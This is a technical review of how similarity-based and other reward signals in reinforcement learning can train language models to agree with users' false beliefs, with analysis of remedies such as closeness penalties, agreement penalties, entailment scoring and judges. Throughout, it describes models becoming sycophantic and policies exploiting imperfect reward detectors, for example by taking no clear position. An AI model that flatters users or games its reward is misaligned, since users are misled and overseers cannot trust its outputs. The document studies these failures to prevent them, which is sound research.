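With κ at 1, agreement goes from 30% to 79% after one round and 83% after two. Developers often use a much weaker penalty. Vojnovic and Yun give 0.04 as a popular training library's default at the time. They also show that GRPO's usual penalty leads to a final policy somewhat different from the exponential one. For a question with two possible answers and very large groups, the higher-scoring answer ends up with probability at least 1/(1 + κ²), or 99.8% at that default, unless its starting probability was zero.

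These calculations greatly overstate the effect for a cosine reward, because responses also differ in length, wording and detail, and all of these affect the score. Suppose this other variation has a standard deviation τ and is unrelated to stance. The average advantage of an agreeing response is then roughly

$$\frac{(1-p)\,\Delta}{\sqrt{p(1-p)\,\Delta^2 + \tau^2}}$$

The table gives its value when 30% of responses agree.

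| Other variation (τ) | Gap of 0.169 | Gap of 0.0165 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.53 | 1.53 |
| 0.01 | 1.51 | 0.92 |
| 0.05 | 1.28 | 0.23 |
| 0.10 | 0.94 | 0.12 |

The denominator now includes variation unrelated to agreement, so less of each advantage reflects stance. The lower rows are probably more realistic for an encoder that is barely sensitive to stance. The scores of the four replies in the earlier table have a standard deviation of about 0.08.

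This dilution slows the drift towards agreement but doesn't stop it. Differences unrelated to stance tend to cancel out over many groups, while a consistent gap keeps pushing the same way. Bhattacharjee and colleagues' results fit this pattern. At step 10, emphasising a value produced a higher agreement score than playing it down for only 14 of the 20 values. By step 250 it did so for all 20, though the average difference was still only 0.05 on a 0 to 6 scale.

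Standardisation also weakens the protection that confidence gives. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) shows that, in large groups with two reward levels, dividing by the standard deviation gives each prompt an extra weight of 1/√(*p*(1 − *p*)), which is largest when *p* is close to 0 or 1. The division raises the push on a prompt with 1% agreement from about 4% to about 20% of the push on a prompt with 50% agreement. A variant called Dr. GRPO leaves the division out.

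In a small group of responses, a confident model may write none that agree with the user. If the reward is simply right or wrong, every response then gets the same reward and the model learns nothing from the group. *PAPO* (2026) reports that the share of responses in such uniform groups rose from about 40% to 69% while a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained. Cosine scores, however, are almost never identical, so GRPO would still rank eight corrections by their similarity to the prompt and magnify any differences between them. Training could then make a model's corrections shorter and less informative even if the model never agreed with the user.

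Two other studies support the concern about magnified differences, though neither measured sycophancy. *Pref-GRPO* (2025) describes the problem in image generation, where dividing by a very small standard deviation turns trivial score differences into large advantages. In *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025), leaving out the division raised a Llama model's length-corrected win rate from 48.74% to 52.57% when the reward came from a preference-trained model. The change made little difference in mathematics, where the rewards were exact.

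### Testing the prediction on reward models

Shapira and colleagues tested how often real reward models favour agreement, using factual questions from Sharma and colleagues' sycophancy tests. In some prompts, the user tentatively suggested an answer, and in others, the user replied to the model's first answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?"

For each prompt, the team generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses by instructing the same model either to support the user's stance or to put factual accuracy first. Three public reward models with about 0.4, 3 and 7 billion parameters, all trained on human preferences, then scored the responses.

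The agreeing responses had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts, and slightly more often when the user challenged an earlier answer. The larger reward models did no better than the smallest. The reward therefore favoured correction on most prompts, and optimisation should make the model less sycophantic there.

Best-of-N sampling supported this. The team separated the prompts by the sign of the gap and sampled ordinary responses from a different model. As *N* grew, the chosen responses became more sycophantic on the prompts where the reward favoured agreement and less sycophantic on the others. Some of this match follows from the test's design, because the same reward model sorted the prompts and chose the responses. But the test does show that a gap measured on responses written for that purpose can predict whether selecting from another model's ordinary responses increases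 or reduces sycophancy.

The team also compared that model with a version trained further by PPO, a reinforcement learning method older than GRPO. The PPO version was more sycophantic across the full set of prompts. This can happen even if most prompts favour correction, because prompts where the model already corrects the user leave little room for improvement.

For example, suppose the gap is 0.169 in favour of agreement on 35% of prompts and 0.169 in favour of correction on the other 65%. Before training, the model agrees 30% of the time on the first set and 5% of the time on the second. With β at 10, agreement rises to 70% on the first set and falls to 1% on the second, so overall agreement rises from about 14% to 25%. The PPO result could have a different cause, since comparing a single pair of models can't establish which feature of the training was responsible.

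The measured gaps may also reflect differences other than stance. An instruction to support the user probably produces warmer and more confident responses, and the team didn't control for length or sentiment. Some prompts also don't contain a false belief. One of the three prompts that the paper shows as a random sample asks for the model's favourite colour and suggests blue.

The theory assumes that training finds the exact optimum. Real training stops early, uses a limited number of samples and changes parameters that many prompts share, so learning to agree on one prompt can affect the answers to others. The formula still applies to a cosine reward, but the figure of 30% to 40% comes from three reward models trained on human preferences. A cosine reward could favour agreement on far more or far fewer prompts, depending on the comparison text.

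## Remedies: penalising closeness, penalising agreement, and testing entailment

If a reward favours replies that stay close to the user's message, the simplest fix is to subtract a penalty for that closeness. This helps only if wrong replies are closer to the prompt than right ones, which depends on where the wrong replies come from.

### Measuring closeness to the question

Marin (2025), in *Semantic Grounding Index*, studied systems that answer questions from a retrieved source, and proposed that their false answers stay near the question instead of moving towards the source. The Semantic Grounding Index (SGI) compares two angles:

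$$\text{SGI} = \frac{\theta(r,q)}{\theta(r,c)}$$

Here *r* is the response, *q* is the question, *c* is the source, and θ is the angle between two embeddings. An index above 1 means the response is closer to the source than to the question.

Marín's 2026 paper on hallucination types tested the index on HaluEval, the collection of plausible ChatGPT errors. The index averaged 1.180 for grounded answers, which the source supports, and 0.910 for hallucinated ones. The mean AUROC across encoders was 0.805. AUROC is the probability that a random grounded answer scores higher than a random hallucinated one, so guessing would give 0.5. Some figures for individual encoders appear under different names in Marín's 2025 and 2026 papers, and one row of the 2026 table repeats the 2025 average, but the overall means barely differ.

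These averages don't show that closeness to the question is the problem, because a ratio can be low when its numerator is small or its denominator is large. In a sample of 500 HaluEval pairs, Marín found that the *correct* answer was closer to the question in 88% to 97% of cases, depending on the encoder. Hallucinated answers with a low index would then be far from the question and even further from the source. Plain cosine similarity to the question, which ranks closer answers higher, had an AUROC of 0.941, better than the index, so penalising closeness would have made results worse on this dataset.

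Answer length could also produce a difference like this. In *Beyond Binary Detection* (2026), an analysis of 15,443 pairs of answers to financial questions, hallucinated answers averaged 76.5 words and faithful ones 35.0. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) reports that simple length measures often matched or beat elaborate hallucination detectors on three sets of questions.

Length probably doesn't fully explain SGI's performance, though. In the 2025 paper, Marin divided the HaluEval answers into thirds by length. The AUROC was 0.771 for short answers, 0.804 for medium ones and 0.893 for long ones. If SGI measured only length, it should have done little better than guessing within each third. Lengths still vary within each third, so length may explain some of these results.

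Marín suspects that HaluEval has another flaw and that a model instructed to write false answers leaves traces of the instruction in its text. To avoid this, Marín had a non-expert write the false answers from memory. For example, when asked how the gene-editing tool CRISPR works, the writer described repairing misfolded proteins. Marín's test has 212 questions in nine areas, including programming, finance and medicine. Marín kept each false answer within 20% of the length of a verified correct one.

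On these pairs, the correct answer was closer to the question only 69% to 78% of the time. The rate was 56.9% in subjects where answers follow a template, such as programming, and 87.8% in subjects that call for an explanation. All the false answers came from one English speaker, and Marín gives no SGI results for them.

Common misconceptions show the opposite pattern. TruthfulQA pairs a true answer to each of 817 questions with a popular false one. Cosine similarity to the question had an AUROC of 0.365 on these pairs, so a random false answer was closer to its question than a random true one about 63% of the time. The true answers tend to be longer and more hedged, which fits the three-coordinate model, where adding information lowers similarity to the prompt.

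So invented details tend to make an answer less similar to the question, while an answer that repeats a familiar misconception can stay similar. Agreeing with a user's false belief is probably more like repeating a misconception, because the belief is already in the prompt. However, none of these tests included a user's opinion.

### Why the index looks better than other embedding detectors

An AUROC of 0.805 seems hard to reconcile with Sinha's finding that embedding detectors flagged every faithful answer in the same collection. One reason is that Sinha measured only an answer's distance from the source, and on HaluEval the distance from the question is very informative.

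The other reason is that Sinha's measure is much stricter. It counts false alarms at a cut-off that catches about 95% of hallucinations, while AUROC averages over all cut-offs. If the scores of hallucinated and grounded answers followed bell curves of equal width, a detector with an AUROC of 0.805 would still flag about 67% of grounded answers at that cut-off.

False-premise prompts are also a bad case for the index because the question and source tend to be close together. For example, a message that calls Sydney the capital shares a topic and most of its words with a source that names Canberra. When the question and source are this close, any response is about equally far from both, and the ratio stays near 1. Marin derives this from the triangle inequality and confirms it on HaluEval, where the AUROC was 0.721 for the third of items with the smallest angle between question and source,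 and 0.832 for the third with the largest.

In the three-coordinate model, with the full correction as the source and *s* at 0.3, the detailed agreement has an index of about 3.5 and "No, it's Canberra" has one of 1.4. The agreement scores higher because it adds as much new content as the source does, and the change of stance hardly affects either angle. The model exaggerates this problem, as it did for similarity to a reference.

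### Subtracting similarity to the prompt

A developer with a reference answer could subtract closeness directly:

$$\text{score}(y) = \cos(f(y), f(y^*)) - \lambda\,\cos(f(y), f(x))$$

The constant λ sets the size of the penalty. Suppose *s* is 1 and the user wrongly says Sydney. The full correction is the reference, so its cosine with the reference is 1, and its cosine with the prompt is 0.676. The detailed agreement has a cosine of 0.857 with the reference and 0.845 with the prompt. The correction leads by 0.143 when there is no penalty. Setting λ to 0.5 lowers the correction's score to 0.662 and the agreement's to 0.435, which widens the lead to 0.227.

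Now suppose the user correctly says Canberra, the reference agrees and adds detail, and the wrong reply is an equally detailed denial. The penalty now falls more heavily on the right answer.

| λ | Lead of the correction when the user is wrong | Lead of the agreement when the user is right |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.143 | 0.143 |
| 0.5 | 0.227 | 0.058 |
| 0.85 | 0.287 | −0.001 |
| 1 | 0.312 | −0.026 |

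The right answer leads by 0.143 + 0.169λ when it corrects the user and by 0.143 − 0.169λ when it agrees, so increasing λ raises the first lead by as much as it lowers the second. If users are right 90% of the time, setting λ to 0.5 cuts the right answer's average lead from 0.143 to 0.075.

When λ is above about 0.85, the wrong denial wins. In general, the crossover is at √((9 + *s*²)/(13 + *s*²)), which is still 0.83 when *s* is 0.3. An encoder trained on negated sentences would widen all the leads but leave the crossover almost unchanged.

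The penalty is better at discouraging restatements. When the user is wrong, setting λ to 0.5 increases the correction's lead over the restatement from 0.324 to 0.486. But the penalty also discourages true restatements. With λ at 1, repeating a correct claim scores −0.155, while a reply unrelated to either text would score 0, so training could push a model off topic. When Pham and colleagues penalised copying from retrieved passages, they saw a comparable side effect in which the model began refusing most questions.

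### Penalising agreement when the premise is false

Subtracting similarity pushes the model away from the user whether or not the user is right. Shapira and colleagues instead propose penalising agreement itself, and only on prompts with a false premise:

$$r_{\text{corrected}}(x,y) = r(x,y) - \lambda(x)\,A(x,y)$$

*A* is 1 if the response endorses the user's stance and 0 if it doesn't. On all other prompts, the reward is unchanged.

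The right size for the penalty follows from the earlier formula, in which optimisation multiplies the odds of agreement by *m*₁/*m*₀, the ratio of the two groups' average weights. A penalty of λ multiplies every agreeing response's weight by *e*^(−βλ). To keep the odds where they started, the two factors must cancel, which gives

$$\lambda^*(x) = \max\left\{0,\ \frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{m_1}{m_0}\right\}$$

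If optimisation would lower agreement anyway, the penalty is 0. Shapira and colleagues prove that, of all policies that don't raise agreement above its original level, the resulting policy is the closest in KL divergence to the one ordinary training would produce.

When each group has a single reward level, the penalty equals the gap Δ. In the earlier example with a gap of 0.169, subtracting 0.169 from the reward of every agreeing response would hold agreement at 30% instead of letting it rise to about 70%.

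When rewards vary more, the required penalty differs from the average gap. For the mix of four replies in the previous section, with β at 10 and *s* at 0.3, the average gap is about 0.033, but keeping agreement at 30% takes a penalty of about 0.045 because the high-scoring restatements count for more. Even with that penalty, replies tell the user less, as restatements rise from 5% to about 15% of all replies and full corrections fall from 65% to about 50%.

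It also preserves whatever sycophancy the original model had. Separate coefficients for every prompt would take a lot of computation and might not carry over to new prompts. Shapira and colleagues therefore also derive a version with one λ for all false-premise prompts, but it holds agreement steady only on average, so agreement can rise on some prompts and fall on others. They didn't train a model with either version.

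As evidence that such penalties can work, they cite *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy* (Papadatos and Freedman, 2024). Papadatos and Freedman trained a probe on a reward model's internal activations to detect sycophantic replies. The new reward was *R* − λ*S*, where *R* is the original reward and *S* is the probe's score. They chose λ so that the penalty varied about three-quarters as much as the reward across replies to the same prompt.

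In one test of sycophancy, a language model gave feedback on 300 poems. The user said they really liked the poem, said they really disliked it, or gave no opinion. GPT-4 then judged whether the feedback given after each stated opinion was more positive than the feedback given without one. A completely sycophantic model would be more positive 100% of the time for liked poems and 0% for disliked ones, while a model unaffected by the user's opinion would have similar rates for both.

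The model wrote up to 32 replies per prompt, and a 13-billion-parameter reward model chose the best. As the number of replies increased, the difference between liked and disliked poems grew with the original reward and shrank with the penalty. This result is useful, but it comes from older models and didn't involve training the policy. The penalty also applied to every prompt, and a poem has no correct verdict, so the experiment couldn't show whether the penalty discouraged justified agreement. Fein and colleagues later found that removing an agreement direction from reward models did discourage justified agreement.

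### Detecting agreement and false premises

A developer who wants to penalise only unjustified agreement needs two detectors, one for agreement and one for false premises. Agreement is often implicit. A reply to "Why did Australia choose Sydney as its capital?" can accept the premise just by discussing the harbour. Shapira and colleagues warn that neutrality is hard to distinguish from mild endorsement, and that a policy trained against an imperfect detector may learn to exploit its mistakes. The policy could, for example, learn to take no clear position.

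Detecting false premises is even harder because most prompts don't contain one. Suppose 5% of prompts contain a false premise, and a detector catches 80% of them while wrongly flagging 5% of the rest. In 1,000 prompts, it would flag 40 with false premises and about 48 without, so more than half of the penalties for agreement would fall on replies that were right to agree.

A developer could avoid this by writing training prompts with premises they know are false. But a developer who knows a premise is false usually knows the right answer too, and could reward that answer directly.

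### Scoring entailment instead of distance

A natural language inference (NLI) model takes two texts together and estimates the probability that the first entails the second, contradicts it or is neutral towards it. With the reference as the first text and the reply as the second, the reward could be the probability of entailment, perhaps minus the probability of contradiction. A reply that copies the reference's wording but swaps the cities should then score low, because it contradicts the reference.

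If the developer used the user's message as the first text in the entailment test, the reward would favour agreement more directly than any cosine similarity does, because a correction contradicts the message.

NLI can also penalise true additions. Sinha's version finds the best-supporting document for each sentence in an answer, then scores the whole answer by its least-supported sentence. A correction that adds one true fact missing from the reference would therefore get a low score.

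On HaluEval, this detector flagged every faithful answer at 94.2% coverage. A combination of two NLI models did much better, with a false positive rate of 57% at 93.2% coverage, but that is still far too high for a detector. Because the sample was small, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 46% to 68%.

NLI did even worse on Marín's human-written test. It identified the false answer in only 57.5% of pairs, with an AUROC of 0.536. On TruthfulQA, its AUROC was 0.311, so it tended to rate false answers above true ones, possibly because the false answers are more confident. But Marín gave the NLI model only the question and the answer, with no source or reference, and a neutral question makes no claim for the answer to contradict. These results are a good reason not to use NLI without a reference, but they provide little evidence about how well it works with one.

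Embeddings can replace NLI in some tasks. In *Embedding Graph Kernel Entropy (EGKE)*, Sankalpana, Vipulanandan and colleagues (2026) detect likely errors by sampling ten answers to the same question and measuring how much they differ. An existing method uses NLI to compare the answers. Sankalpana and colleagues used embeddings instead and got an average AUROC of 0.793 over 30 combinations of model and dataset, slightly higher than the methods they compared it with. The models were older ones with about 7 billion parameters.

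This method works because an uncertain model tends to give answers that differ in content as well as stance. It would miss consistent sycophancy, since a model that answers "Sydney" ten times out of ten looks certain.

### Scoring the probability of the reference answer

Some newer methods use the policy itself to score its answers, without an encoder or a separate judge. In Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers*, the method is called VeriFree. The policy reads a question *x* and writes its reasoning *z*. The developer then appends the reference answer *y*\* and uses the probability that the policy would have written it as the reward:

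$$R = \pi(y^* \mid x, z)$$

If the reasoning makes the reference answer, "Canberra", 90% probable, VeriFree gives a reward of 0.9. An exact check would give 1 nine times out of ten and 0 otherwise, so VeriFree's reward has the same average but less random variation. Training also makes the reference answer more probable, in proportion to the reward, so the policy learns little from attaching the right answer to reasoning that leads elsewhere.

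Training a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model this way raised its score on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam, from 33.3% to 46.9%. Training with a separate model that checked the answers gave 47.0%.

Agreeing with the user raises this reward only if it makes the reference more probable. But the equivalence with exact checking assumes that only one wording is correct, which is more realistic for a short answer such as "Canberra" than for a full explanation. If a policy gave each word of a 16-word reference correction a probability of 0.8, the whole correction would have a probability of only about 0.03, even if the policy would have given an equally good correction in different words.

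Xiao, Xu and Cao (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Conditional Expectation Reward*, handle varied wording better. Their method, CER, does score the model's own answer *a*. The policy writes *M* solutions *s*₁ to *s*_M to the question *q*, and the reward is

$$R(a) = \frac{\sum_j \pi(a \mid s_j, q)\,\pi(a^* \mid s_j, q)}{\sum_j \pi(a \mid s_j, q)}$$

This is the average probability of the reference answer *a*\*, with more weight on the solutions that make the model's own answer probable. In one example, the question is whether quantum physics is deterministic and the reference is "No". Answers such as "Quantum physics is not deterministic" also earned a positive reward, although an exact check would have given them none.

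CER can also give credit to wrong answers. For a counting problem with the answer 14, it gave 0.752 to 14, 0.313 to 13 and almost nothing to 94. The formula gives credit to 13 because some solutions leave both 13 and 14 probable. Xiao and colleagues attribute the score to 13 being numerically close to 14, but the formula doesn't measure numerical distance.

That matters for a model that defers to the user inconsistently. Suppose one solution makes "Canberra" 60% probable and "Sydney" 40%, and another reverses the two. CER gives "Canberra" 0.52 and "Sydney" 0.48. If the probabilities are 95% and 5% instead, the rewards are 0.905 and 0.095. The method separates right from wrong answers clearly only when each solution makes one answer much more probable than the others.

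Xiao and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on university-level questions and tested it on six benchmarks in mathematics and general knowledge. Its average score was 48.7% when trained with CER, 47.7% with a separate checking model, 46.5% with exact matching and 44.9% with VeriFree. Averaging CER with a rule-based check gave 49.0%. VeriFree scored lowest here, in contrast to Zhou and colleagues' results, so its performance may depend on the training data and setup. None of these benchmarks measured agreement with a mistaken user.

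### Judges with a reference or a checklist

A judge that receives the question, the response and a reference answer can mark the response correct or incorrect whatever its wording. *The Illusion of Progress* compared such verdicts with labels from three people on 200 answers, selected to include many on which a GPT-4o mini judge disagreed with ROUGE, the word-overlap score. The judge's agreement with the human labels was 0.723, compared with 0.142 for ROUGE. Both methods caught 95.7% of the errors, but 73.6% of the answers the judge marked as wrong were wrong, compared with 40.1% for ROUGE.

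In that study, refusing to answer counted as an error, which makes sense for trivia questions with known answers. In a reward, this rule would cause the same problem as RAGAS's score of zero for evasive answers, so a judge for false-premise prompts needs instructions to accept honest admissions of ignorance.

Zhou and colleagues note that judges used as training rewards also require a strong model, take up memory during training, and give the policy something to exploit. Showing the judge a neutral version of the question would at least keep the user's opinion from influencing the score.

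A checklist divides the verdict into separate checks. For the prompt about Sydney, a judge could check whether the reply names Canberra as the capital and whether it avoids endorsing Sydney. The reward is the share of checks that the reply passes. A reply that hedges by naming both cities as the capital would fail the second check.

A checklist can still reward agreement if it gives every item the same weight. If one of five items concerns the user's false claim and the others concern tone, clarity, length and detail, a polished reply that agrees with it scores 0.8. The developer can prevent this by giving no credit unless the reply gets the disputed fact right. The judge can also misapply the items, as Yu, Wang and colleagues' criteria-based reward model sometimes did.

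### When removing one bias strengthens another

A penalty can reduce the feature it targets and still make a model worse. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, describe how suppressing one unwanted feature can lead training to reinforce another that tends to occur with it. They demonstrated this by training a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with GRPO and subtracting a per-token penalty from the reward. They did four training runs at each of three penalty strengths, including zero.

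| Measure | No length penalty | Strongest length penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average response length, in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Confidence the model stated | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separated right from wrong answers (AUROC) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA | 56% | 41% |

The penalty shortened responses as intended, but the model became more confident and less accurate. Training without the penalty left confidence and accuracy at their original levels, so reinforcement learning alone doesn't explain the change. One likely reason is that expressing doubt takes extra words, and reward models tend to favour confident replies. Accuracy on a multiple-choice exam didn't change, so a developer who checked only length and exam scores would have missed the problem.

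The length penalty did not significantly change how often the model gave in to users. But Lamparth and colleagues have other evidence that length and sycophancy are connected. They examined 14,375 responses from eight models to Reddit posts about personal conflicts in which other users had judged the poster to be in the wrong. Responses that took the poster's side were about 125 characters shorter on average, after controlling for the model and the prompt. A length penalty could therefore favour siding with the user, although their training experiment didn't detect this.

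Penalising agreement could encourage vague replies, unnecessary disagreement or refusals, and penalising closeness to the prompt could encourage padding. These are predictions, and Lamparth and colleagues tested neither penalty in training.

They also prove that an evaluator can't tell from scores on a fixed set of responses whether a remedy worked, even if the evaluator knows the true quality of every response. The same reward can lead to different behaviour when training starts from a different model, because each model writes different responses for the reward to reinforce. Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published works on reducing reward biases, including their own earlier work on removing bias directions, and found none that reported enough evidence to rule out substitution.

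They recommend testing the corrected reward in best-of-N sampling or a short training run, with at least two different starting models, and measuring the length, confidence and sycophancy of the resulting responses as well as their correctness.

### Testing with paired prompts

For sycophancy, the test needs paired prompts that ask the same question, with the user suggesting the right answer in one and a wrong answer in the other. The invented results below show why both prompts are necessary.

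| Model | Accuracy when the user is right | Accuracy when the user is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Before the remedy | 95% | 60% |
| After remedy A | 75% | 80% |
| After remedy B | 94% | 80% |

Remedy A has mostly taught the model to disagree, whereas remedy B has made it better at telling when the user is wrong. The remedies look equally good on prompts where the user is mistaken, but remedy A's average over both kinds of prompt is still 77.5%. The poem experiment used a similar pair of opinions, but only a question with a known answer can distinguish these two outcomes.

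The test also needs a neutral version of each question, to rule out ignorance as an explanation, and separate counts of restatements, bare denials and replies that take no position.
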